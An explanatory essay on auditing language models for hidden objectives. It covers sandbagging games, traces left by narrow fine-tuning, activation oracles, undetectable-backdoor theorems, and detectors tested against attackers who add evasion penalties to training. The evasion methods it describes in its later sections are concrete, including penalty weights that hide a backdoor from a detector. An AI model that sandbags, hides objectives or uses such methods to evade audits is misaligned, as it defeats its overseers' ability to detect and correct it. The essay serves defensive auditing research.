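Even an agent that looks at the right evidence may not form the right hypothesis. For the model that writes expected test results into its code, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The relevance of those features is easy to see if you already know the hidden behaviour, but the agent had to infer the behaviour from the features, which is much harder.

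The gap makes it risky to choose a tool based on tests without an investigator, such as those behind the figures on the LoRAcle card. A weakness of Claude Haiku 4.5 may partly explain the gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it could narrow as agents improve. They used 12 of the models included in the final scores to develop filters for the noisy output of sparse autoencoders and oracles, which gave these white-box tools a reasonable chance. A lack of tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the weak results for sparse autoencoders.

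### Models that hide their abilities

All the AuditBench behaviours are things a model does. An auditor may also need to find out whether a model is *sandbagging*, which means doing worse on a test than it could. A sandbagging model's wrong answers may look just like those of a model that can't do the task.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published an auditing game in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to detect them. Ten methods, including prompting, probes of the models' internals and further training to bring out hidden abilities, failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably. *Diff Mining* (2026), apparently describing the same game, reports that the auditing team classified only one of five models correctly. The method that ranks surprising continuations, which did so well on AuditBench, also failed on these models. In one model, it revealed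 an overuse of double negatives, which the first team had planted as a distraction.

After ten failures, a later test by Shenoy and colleagues is encouraging. They tried an introspection adapter on two sandbagging models from this game, and it reported sandbagging more often for them than for any models that don't sandbag (33.0 percent of responses, against 15.8 percent for comparable AuditBench models).

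But it is a weak signal, because a report of sandbagging is only about 2.1 times as likely from a sandbagging model as from another (33.0/15.8). If one model in ten sandbags, a single report raises the probability from 10 to 19 percent. Many responses from the same model would give a more precise rate, but the rate to expect from a model that doesn't sandbag would still be uncertain. With only two sandbagging models, nobody knows how much the rate varies. The adapter was also different from the one that scored 59 percent on AuditBench. Its training included models that sandbag, which the researchers had found to help on these two models, but it still did not describe specifically how either one sandbags.

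A better control would be a model that matches the audited model in everything except the hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses such pairs. The auditor fine-tunes 3 to 25 percent of a model's weights towards a suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the model learns it. Models that already have the behaviour need fewer steps than the controls, though the difference disappears if the auditor tunes too many weights. The paper includes tests on seven AuditBench models. The method doesn't require the model to disclose the behaviour, but the auditor has to specify it first. An auditor could therefore use the method to follow up a suspicion raised by another tool.

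## Whether the tools read the objective or only traces of the training data

Researchers make most model organisms by *narrow fine-tuning*, which means further training a finished chat model on texts that mostly concern one subject or habit. Commercial chatbots get much broader training. If narrow training leaves traces that broad training doesn't, an auditing tool can score well on model organisms just by detecting those traces. A high score would then be weak evidence that the tool works on models whose faults arose in another way.

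Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, describe an early sign of the problem. Slocum had trained false facts into models to make test cases for audits, and the models sometimes mentioned the facts in largely unrelated conversations. Two colleagues then applied the logit lens and found words about the false facts in the middle layers before anyone had asked a relevant question, which meant the test cases were too easy.

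### What activation differences reveal on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this observation into a method:

1. Run the base model and the tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the tuned model's and average over all passages. Call the result δ.
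3. Convert δ into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, then see which tokens the model finds most likely.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, using the largest multiple that still gives coherent text.

Averaging removes what is specific to each passage and leaves what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text. In a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, δ produced words such as "culinary", and a request for a joke produced text about cake.

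The researchers tried this on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, and the others gave bad advice, kept a secret word or had a hidden liking for cats. An agent built on GPT-5 received the results, could ask both models a few questions, and then described the fine-tuning. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. The description usually needed only the broad subject to get a 2, and needed details to get a higher grade.

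| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned models with versions from before any chat training. The difference between these models includes all the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, but the narrow fine-tuning still dominated, and chat training alone left little or no trace.

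Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cake, a model can lower its training penalty by leaning towards cake all the time. To test this, they took each activation of the tuned model and replaced only the part that lies along δ with the base model's:

h′ = P·h(base) + (I − P)·h(tuned), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

P keeps the part of a vector along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. For example, if δ points along the first axis, h(tuned) = (5, 2) and h(base) = (1, 3), then h′ = (1, 2). This replacement made predictions of the fine-tuning texts worse in all three models tested. It made predictions of ordinary text better in two of them, as one would expect if δ represents a habit that helps only on the training set. In the third, a Gemma model, almost any replacement of this kind did some harm, so the result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

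This kind of overfitting should weaken if the training texts are more varied. The researchers kept 40,000 documents with false facts and added ordinary web text. Adding as few as 4,000 passages reduced the traces considerably. With 40,000 added, no agent's average grade was above 2. In one Llama model, the traces fell to the level of an untuned model almost at once, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

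Minder and colleagues conclude that the traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning and much stronger than those realistic training would leave. They warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for broadly trained ones, and advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated training data as they can without losing the trained behaviour.

This warning applies less to auditing bought adapters. Cloud and Slocum themselves note that some commercial fine-tuning, such as the jobs customers run through OpenAI's service, is narrow. The firm's contractor probably also trained on a narrow set of texts, so the traces should be there, though most of them would be about refunds.

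### Tests with ordinary data mixed in

Some of the same researchers later showed that dilution hides the traces from one method without removing them. *Diff Mining* compares *logits*, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. It runs both models on ordinary text and records, at each position, the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. The tokens recorded most often serve as the description of the fine-tuning. This can detect a small rise in a word's logit even when the word is still far too improbable to appear in an answer. The method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning text.

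The method also found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 errors in the public version of Anthropic's reward-seeking model, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Several of the top tokens were spellings of "AI", which the paper takes as a sign that the method found the theme behind the errors. That seems generous, since training on almost any documents about AI could have the same effect. With Spanish text, the method picked out words for colours, which match an error that the invented documents described but that the researchers held back when they trained the model to exploit the others. These words may reflect the documents or the model's wider aim, and we can't tell which from the list. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and code, one group of tokens was plainly a trace of the data, since it consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters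 from the training documents' headings.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same behaviours into models in different ways. They gave small models, with about a billion weights each, one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They installed each quirk in seven ways. Six added it after the model's normal training, using sample conversations, invented documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh changed part of the data in the model's original DPO stage, so the model learned the quirk during its normal preference training. They adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed a given quirk about equally often.

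Unrelated data did not reliably make the quirks harder to find. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered the success rate in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' result, although the two studies used different quirks and tools.

How a quirk was installed mattered far more. Versions with the quirk built into the original DPO stage were usually among the hardest to audit. The researchers also trained 96 *students*, clean models of a different family that learned a quirk only from another model's answers. Investigators using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in directly trained models, 16.3 percent in students of those models, and 5.6 percent in students of DPO-trained models. Changing the source of the training texts also changed the results, but changing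 their order made little difference.

The oracles performed differently on models that show the behaviour equally often, so much of their success evidently depends on how the models acquired it. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the odd style of the fine-tuning texts makes ordinary model organisms easy to audit, and that students don't pick up this style. But the students may instead store the quirk in a form that is harder to interpret. Replication on larger models would help decide between these explanations.

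Unrealistic training can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined eleven earlier studies and found that none had fully measured whether its models could still hold a normal conversation. One published set of models had learned to answer "yes" or "no" to questions about buying a car, and a damaged model from this set gave no reasons when asked for them. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

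Their remedy is to average the tuned model with its base:

W = (1 − q)·W₀ + q·W(tuned), with q between 0 and 1.

For a LoRA adapter, this multiplies the weight difference by q. It can restore normal conversation but leaves every direction in the adapter unchanged, so a LoRAcle, which receives the directions without their strengths, would get the same input as before. Models made this way may therefore be more realistic tests of tools that use activations, but no harder for some tools that use weights.

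### Finding a subject without finding the aim

A tool can detect a real behaviour and still miss the aim behind it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles detected that a model was tuned on financial advice but not that the advice was bad. LoRAcles may attach a correct fact to the wrong name. Paul's classifier, which seemed to detect harmful objectives, got an AUC of 0.00 when he changed the training method. Introspection adapters often reported behaviours that models didn't have. They revealed habits of the reward-seeking model but never its aim.

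The best evidence that the tools read the objective is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents used natural language autoencoders to find the root cause of that model's behaviour. But the agents could combine many descriptions and test their ideas, so their success doesn't show that any single description contained the objective.

How much this distinction matters depends on the hidden objective. If the contractor trained the chatbot on conversations that recommend one brand of kettle, a trace of those conversations is enough to prompt the firm to look for the preference. But a trace of the training data would mislead an auditor in a case like CoinRun, where training rewarded the agent for reaching the coin and the agent instead learned to run to the right.

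One of Minder and colleagues' models counts against the view that tools detect only the subject of the training texts. The model liked cats, though it had been trained only on number sequences. The activation differences still produced words such as "cat" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without asking any questions. Since the texts never mentioned cats, the method must have detected something the model had learned. But this is only one model, and a liking for cats is much simpler than a hidden objective.

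### Oracles that fail on the concept they were trained around

A trained tool also carries traces of its own training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested whether an oracle gets better at auditing a particular model if it trains on that model's activations. The test used versions of Qwen3-8B that each kept one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some versions gave hints, while others refused to discuss the word. The researchers trained a separate oracle on each version's activations and another on the original model's, using the same questions and answers for all of them.

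For models that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, the oracles named the secret word this often:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at finding "leaf" but could still find other words. When the researchers made a model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle tended to miss only "leaf" and the "moon" oracle only "moon". With models that refused to discuss their word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

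The information was still inside the failing oracles. A simple classifier trained on an oracle's own activations could identify the secret word far more often than chance, and when the researchers switched off the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23, the probability of the correct word rose. So the problem is in how the oracle turns that information into an answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret word because it was in the background of every training example and rarely part of the right answer.

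An auditor should therefore be wary of training an oracle on the suspect model, even if they control the training. By the same reasoning, an oracle trained on a flawed base model might overlook that model's flaws, though this experiment, which covered five secret words in one base model, did not test that.

The experiment also shows how easily a test can detect traces of the training data instead of the concept it is meant to find. Simple classifiers could identify a model's secret word from its activations almost perfectly, even on unrelated prompts. But the training and test data both included activations from the same tuned models, so the paper warns that the classifiers may have learned to recognise each model rather than its word.

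*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) advises researchers to choose test questions that are hard to answer from the text alone, and to check this directly, to make sure that an oracle isn't just reconstructing the prompt.

### How well an oracle's confidence tracks its accuracy

An unreliable oracle is easier to use if it is less confident when it is wrong. A confidence score is *well calibrated* if answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Torrielli and colleagues measured this in the secret-word test, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method of getting a score. They sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated

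calibration error = Σ (nᵢ/N) · |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where nᵢ is the number of answers in band i and N is the total. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time someone asked for its confidence but was right only 21.7 percent of the time. Nearly all its answers fall in the top band, so its error is |0.217 − 1| = 0.783.

The AUC here compares right answers with wrong ones, and the ranges cover the four oracles.

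| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.56 to 0.78 | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| The probability it gives to the label "very high" | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| The probability it gives to its answer | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Its relative probability for each of 20 listed words | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.92 to 0.96 |

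An auditor should therefore ignore an oracle's stated confidence. If the auditor has a list of possible answers, the probabilities the oracle assigns to them are much more useful, and the more confident half of its answers were right at least 90% of the time. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list. The best they can do is sample many answers and check the most frequent ones, which ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than not. Five known secret words were enough to tune this method for other secret words. There is no comparable set of known hidden objectives, and a confidence score tuned on one-word secrets may not be accurate for objectives.

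### What a flag is worth among 10,000 adapters

Even a tool with good scores can produce mostly false alarms if harmful adapters are rare. If a site screens 10,000 adapters and 1 percent are harmful, a tool that catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others will flag 90 harmful adapters and 495 harmless ones.

| | Adapters | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
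| Harmless | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or 15 percent. In general, if p is the share of harmful adapters, c the share of them the tool catches and f its false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

Half the flags will be right only if the tool raises no more than 90 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless adapters, so its false positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent. Researchers would need to test about 330 typical harmless adapters without a false alarm to be reasonably sure of such a low rate. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 per model family.

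A second test can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first tool's. With the same error rates, it will confirm 81 of the 90 harmful adapters and wrongly confirm about 25 of the 495 harmless ones, so about 77 percent of the remaining flags will be right. But if both tools respond to narrow fine-tuning, they will make the same mistakes. A harmless adapter trained only on recipes or legal contracts is also narrow and could set off both. The number of innocent uploaders a site accuses therefore depends partly on whether its tools detect the objective or only traces of the training data.

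### A test that would separate the two explanations

To find out what a tool detects, researchers would have to vary the training data, the method and the objective separately.

| Test | If the tool detects the objective | If it detects traces of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Same texts, opposite objectives | Its answers differ | Its answers are the same |
| Same objective, different texts and methods | Its answers are the same | Its answers differ |
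| Known objective from broad, realistic training | It still works | It mostly fails |

Preference data suit the first test well. Researchers could run DPO on the same pairs of answers with the original preference labels and with the labels swapped, using many random seeds for both. The texts would be identical, so a tool that reported "harmlessness" for every model would have detected only the subject of the texts. Paul trained his DPO models only on swapped labels.

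Szablewski and colleagues have largely carried out the second test for activation oracles and several other tools, and the results favour the view that the tools read only traces of the training data. They also made a start on the third test by building a quirk into the original DPO stage of some versions of their model, and the oracles succeeded on those versions only 10.8 percent of the time. But this changed only one stage of a small model's development, and the researchers expect faults from earlier stages to be even harder to detect.

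Szablewski and colleagues' quirks are also habits with no further aim behind them, so a tool could pass all three tests on such models without finding an aim. Testing for an aim requires models that pursue one in situations their training never covered, as Anthropic's reward-seeking model did when researchers told it about new errors. Researchers could use the tool to produce a description of the model's aim, then see whether someone who has never used the model can predict from that description what it will do in a new situation. A list of subjects from the training data would not help much with that prediction.

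## What changes when someone is trying to defeat the audit

Researchers who build model organisms want to test auditing tools fairly, but a contractor who has hidden a brand preference in a chatbot wants the firm's audit to fail. The contractor can prepare for the audit because most of the tools are public. For example, Shenoy and colleagues released their introspection adapters with the models and data behind them, so a contractor could try one on the chatbot before delivering it.

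### Four kinds of adversary

How an adversary can prepare depends on what it controls.

| Adversary | What it can change | When | What it knows of the audit | Evidence that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | Only the training examples | Before the provider trains the model | Published methods, but not the provider's own settings | Tests with cipher datasets; auditing agents that read the data |
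| A party that releases finished weights | The data, the training and the file itself | Until delivery | Published tools, which it can try on its own model | Detectors tested against attackers who know of them; proofs about backdoors |
| The developer | Everything, including the base model, the records and the auditor's access | At any time | Often every detail, because it hosts the audit | Proofs about outsourced training; hardly any experiments |
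| A model that acts differently when it expects inspection | Its answers, and through them what further training reinforces | During tests and training | Whatever its training texts describe and the prompt gives away | Sandbagging games; signs of unspoken suspicion in its activations |

The firm with the chatbot faces a party that releases finished weights, but much of the encouraging evidence is about a customer who supplies only data and has far less control.

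A model that acts differently under inspection is a special case because it can do so without anyone intending it to. Most of the evidence about such models still comes from models that researchers trained to sandbag.

### Silence in conversation

Sheshadri and colleagues used only text to train the AuditBench models not to confess. The penalty depended on the probabilities the model assigned to the words of a reply, so it would have been just as low for a model that didn't confess but whose activations held the hidden information where any activation oracle could find it. The researchers also measured the result in conversation.

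To test resistance to a tool, someone would have to add a second term to the penalty:

L = L_text + λ·D.

Here D is the tool's score for "this model hides something", and λ sets how much weight the adversary puts on evading it. The AuditBench models were trained without this evasion term, so scores on them don't measure how well a tool that reads weights or activations would do against a contractor who trained the chatbot to evade it.

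The scores probably overstate how well the audit would work against someone trying to defeat it. White-box tools already lowered the agent's success on the models with KTO training, though nobody had designed that training to defeat the tools.

### Stating the trust boundary

A 2026 study found that introspection adapters are unreliable when the adversary controls the released weights. The adapters' lead author replied that the team had assumed a provider such as Anthropic runs the fine-tuning and the customer supplies only data. The cipher experiment fits this assumption.

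The finding and the reply are compatible because they place the *trust boundary* differently. This boundary separates what the adversary can touch from what the auditor assumes is safe. A provider assumes its whole training process is safe, but the firm can assume this only of its own computers, because the file comes from outside. The adapters' success on ciphers is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a contractor who prepares the file to defeat an audit. The firm could easily have missed this, since the paper's abstract recommends the adapters for auditing fine-tuned models in general.

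Research on protecting image classifiers from manipulated pictures had the same trouble. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences in 2018 and found that seven mainly obstructed the attacker's usual way of searching for weaknesses. Attacks tailored to those defences got around them. Researchers in that field now expect anyone proposing a defence to state what the attacker can know and change, and to test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it. A paper on auditing should also state when the adversary can act, because a sound tool can become unreliable if someone alters the model's weights after the tool is trained but before it is used.

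### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools can't remove the problem entirely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could build in a backdoor, then sell approvals by telling customers which few digits of an application to alter.

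They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test T gives almost the same results on backdoored classifiers h̃ as on honestly trained classifiers h:

|P(T(h̃) = 1) − P(T(h) = 1)| ≈ 0.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. The paper proves that undetectable backdoors exist in these cases:

| What the auditor can do | Classifiers covered | What the proof assumes |
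|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Any | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Read all the weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points), or about finding a sparse pattern in noise, are hard |

These assumptions are standard in cryptography and theoretical computer science. Even an auditor who also had the original classifier could not find, by querying, an input on which it and the backdoored classifier differ. Good behaviour in conversation therefore can't rule out a backdoor, however long the test.

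The result about reading the weights is much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept because, unlike ordinary training, it doesn't go on to adjust the first layer. They don't prove that a backdoor can be hidden this well in a language model. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" goes too far. The theorems show that some backdoors escape every efficient test, but a real contractor may use a cruder backdoor that a test could detect.

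The theorems also cover only backdoors that affect a vanishingly small share of ordinary inputs. They don't cover a chatbot that recommends one particular kettle to ordinary customers, which the firm could catch by counting recommendations.

A firm may be unable to disable a backdoor by training the network further. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A firm that tried to train such a network would notice that it wasn't changing, which makes the result less alarming.

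### Catching a backdoor when someone uses it

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier problem as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and a function f.
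2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender gets a full description of the function. If time is no object, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* d of the class from which the attacker picks functions. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "yes if x is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single point either way, but no such rule says yes to a smaller number and no to a larger one. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

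max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means "proportional to dε, within constant factors".

To check a suspicious input, the defender collects the function's answers on about m = 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that they probably include none of the altered ones, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the function's real answer. The chance of error is provably at most about 3d/m.

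Suppose d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. Then m is 200,000 and the error is at most about 0.15 percent. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, m is only 200 and the bound 3d/m is 1.5, which guarantees nothing. Large neural networks can fit a huge number of arbitrary answers, so their VC dimension is enormous and the guarantee applies only to extremely rare triggers.

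This general method also takes too long to run in practice. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists too. Sometimes defence is even easier than learning. A *decision tree* checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a final node, called a leaf, which gives the answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf thirty checks deep about once in a billion times. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve such a deep leaf, so the defender only needs to count the bits the tree checked. This defence runs the tree only on the input in question and inspects how it reached its answer, which is also what auditors hope to do with a network's activations.

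Christiano and colleagues show that for circuits of reasonable size, a class that includes neural networks, every efficient defender faces at least one attacker against which it does not do noticeably better than guessing. The result assumes that hard-to-reverse functions exist and that an efficient method can scramble a circuit so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from.

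Some real backdoors may still be detectable. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a scrambled circuit, though it might produce something obscure in a looser sense. In their proof, a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger. They suggest that access to the training process might likewise help someone audit a real model.

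Christiano and colleagues' positive results also don't carry over directly to an audit. They apply to a monitor such as WeightWatch, which checks inputs while the model is in use, not to a firm deciding whether to accept a file. A contractor can also choose the trigger, but in their game the trigger is random because, they say, undetectable backdoors would otherwise be too easy to insert.

The same assumption fails for a model that cooperates only when something in the prompt suggests that it is in training. In this case, the "trigger" depends on the training data and the network's design. Christiano and colleagues distrust defences based on learning here, because a similar learning process produced the problem. They have more hope for defences like the one for decision trees, which might detect the mechanism a model uses to conclude that it is in training.

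### Detectors tested against informed attackers

An attacker who knew the weights and queries of Xu and colleagues' trojan detector evaded it by adding the detector's score to the training loss as a penalty, with weight λ = 1. The resulting networks lost almost no accuracy, and their trojans still worked.

The researchers then made the detector partly unpredictable. They gave the meta-classifier fixed random weights and tuned only the queries. The attacker knew the procedure but not the weights, so the attacker drew different random weights, tuned queries for them and trained networks to evade the resulting detector.

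| Detector with random weights | Average AUC over nine tests | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trojans | 0.96 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Trojans trained to evade another random version | 0.89 | 0.76 to 0.97 |

This defence takes little extra compute because the auditor can reuse the shadow models, which are the slow part to train, and retrain only the meta-classifier, which took about two minutes on the digit task. However, it depends on secrecy, and the attacker trained against only one random version. An attacker who trained against many at once might evade more of them. The experiment also used small classifiers, so it doesn't show that randomness would protect a LoRAcle.

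Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a detector for language models that needs no examples of hidden behaviour. The auditor takes a clean public model, the *anchor*, and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training minimises

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖h_anchor(x, l) − h_suspect(x, l)‖²,

the squared difference between the two models' activations, summed over layers l and averaged over N prompts x. The anchor learns the suspect's ordinary computation, but not what happens after a trigger that the prompts don't contain. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for those where they still disagree.

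One suspect model produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't set off the backdoor, but they still produced the largest disagreement among 518 groups of prompts, so an auditor who had never thought of this trigger would still get a strong hint. The method also worked on a model that fails multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contains a password. Multiple-choice questions stood out from other prompts by more than 11 standard deviations, and auditors can easily include such questions.

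The informed attacker trained the Harry Potter backdoor with an extra penalty for activations that differ from the original anchor's. One version applied the penalty to prompts that resemble the trigger without setting it off, and the other also applied it to ordinary prompts.

| Weight of the penalty | Similar prompts: backdoor works | Similar prompts: rank of Harry Potter group | With ordinary prompts: backdoor works | With ordinary prompts: rank of Harry Potter group |
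|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but the table shows only that suppressing the signal weakens the backdoor. At a weight of 10, the backdoor still worked 48 percent of the time, while the revealing group fell to rank 31, where an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it. A contractor might accept a backdoor that works half the time. Haselhorst and colleagues call the test preliminary because it covers a single backdoor, and they warn that a clean result doesn't prove nothing is hidden.

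The detector also depends on the hidden behaviour being rare. If the chatbot's brand preference affects ordinary conversations in the matching set, the anchor will learn it too and the disagreement will disappear. Exact passwords are also hard to detect, because no similar prompts reveal them.

*Differential auditing* helps the auditor by providing a second model for comparison. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* (2026), a red team trains two similar models, one on harmless data only and the other on data that includes a hidden harmful behaviour. The two perform almost equally well on harmless data, and a blue team has to identify the compromised one. With image networks and hints from the red team, methods that search for inputs that fool a network were right every time. Other methods, such as adding random noise or comparing the models' internals, gave mixed results. A perfect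 score is convincing only over many rounds, because a random guess is right half the time and five guesses in a row would all be right once in 32 attempts.

Few of these methods carried over to language models, where the blue team needed hints about the kind of text that brings out the behaviour. This is discouraging for the firm, which has no such hints and no matching version of the chatbot trained without any hidden objective. It may have the base model, but the differences between that and the chatbot come from everything the contractor did, including the legitimate training on refunds.

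### A compromised base model

Activation oracles and most other trained tools for language models are compromised if the base model they are built on is compromised. The contractor may have supplied the base model, or someone may have tampered with a public model before either party downloaded it. In either case, methods that subtract the base model can't find the flaw, and introspection adapters are less likely to report it.

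An auditor can reduce the risk by using a tool with a different origin from the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues say their anchor can come from another model family, and in some of their tests it was related to the suspect model but not an ancestor of it. However, two models that different companies trained to refuse harmful requests will still disagree about some of them, and the auditor may mistake that disagreement for tampering. The anchor also has to be clean, so the auditor still has to trust one model.

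### Training on the verdict

Xu and colleagues' attacker defeated the detector by using its verdict as a training signal. A well-meaning developer can defeat a detector the same way by accident. Suppose an introspection adapter reports that a chatbot prefers one brand, and the developer trains the chatbot with a penalty for that report until it no longer appears. The training may have removed the preference, or it may have left the preference in place and stopped the adapter from reporting it. Both outcomes lower the penalty equally, so the developer can't tell from the missing report which one occurred.

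Selecting models by their verdicts has a milder form of the same effect. Imagine a training recipe that always produces a hidden flaw, and a tool that catches 90 percent of flawed models. Each time the tool raises an alarm, the developer retrains with a new random seed. If the tool's misses are independent, the chance that a flawed model passes within ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

A model that passes the audit on the tenth attempt deserves much less confidence than one that passes on the first, even if nobody tried to fool the classifier. An auditor therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed and what the developer changed after each failure.

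### What an auditor can do about it

The firm's strongest option is to ask for the training data and procedure, then run the fine-tuning itself or pay someone else to do it. The contractor would then supply only data, like a customer of a fine-tuning service, and the evidence from those services would apply. This takes computing time, and the contractor may refuse to hand over the data. Poisoned data would also remain a danger, including datasets that look harmless to a reader, like the number sequences.

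Goldwasser and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the contractor trains the model and supplies a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed procedure. The client would also have to control or verify the random numbers used in training, because their backdoor for networks with random features tampers only with these. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The method suits clients who need only computing power, because a client who hires a contractor for expertise can't specify the whole procedure in advance.

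None of this protects an outsider from a developer that controls its own pipeline. In that case, it helps if the developer uses one set of tools to find and fix problems while an outside auditor keeps another set out of training for the final check. Xu and colleagues' result with random weights gives some reason for optimism, since networks trained to evade one version of the detector were mostly still detectable by another. But each time the auditor reports a failure and the developer trains in response, the reserved tools lose some of their independence. They work best if the auditor uses them rarely and reveals little about how they produce their results.

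An auditor can also combine tools that fail for different reasons. On AuditBench, activation oracles and one kind of steering each beat plain conversation on eight of the 14 behaviours, and Petri's reports helped with some behaviours while making others harder to find. If two tools each miss 20 percent of hidden behaviours independently, both will miss only 4 percent, but that rises to 20 percent if they miss the same behaviours. Combining tools also produces more false alarms. If each tool has a 5 percent false positive rate and their errors are independent, acting on an alarm from either one raises the rate to 9.75 percent.

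These figures assume that nobody has designed the model to defeat the tools. A contractor who knows both tools can train the model to evade both, so the firm may gain little by adding another published tool that reads the same activations. The firm would do better to pair such a tool with a search of the training data and its own count of how often the chatbot recommends each brand to ordinary customers. Even a contractor who has trained the chatbot to evade an activation oracle can't hide a preference from that count without giving up most of the sales the preference was meant to produce.
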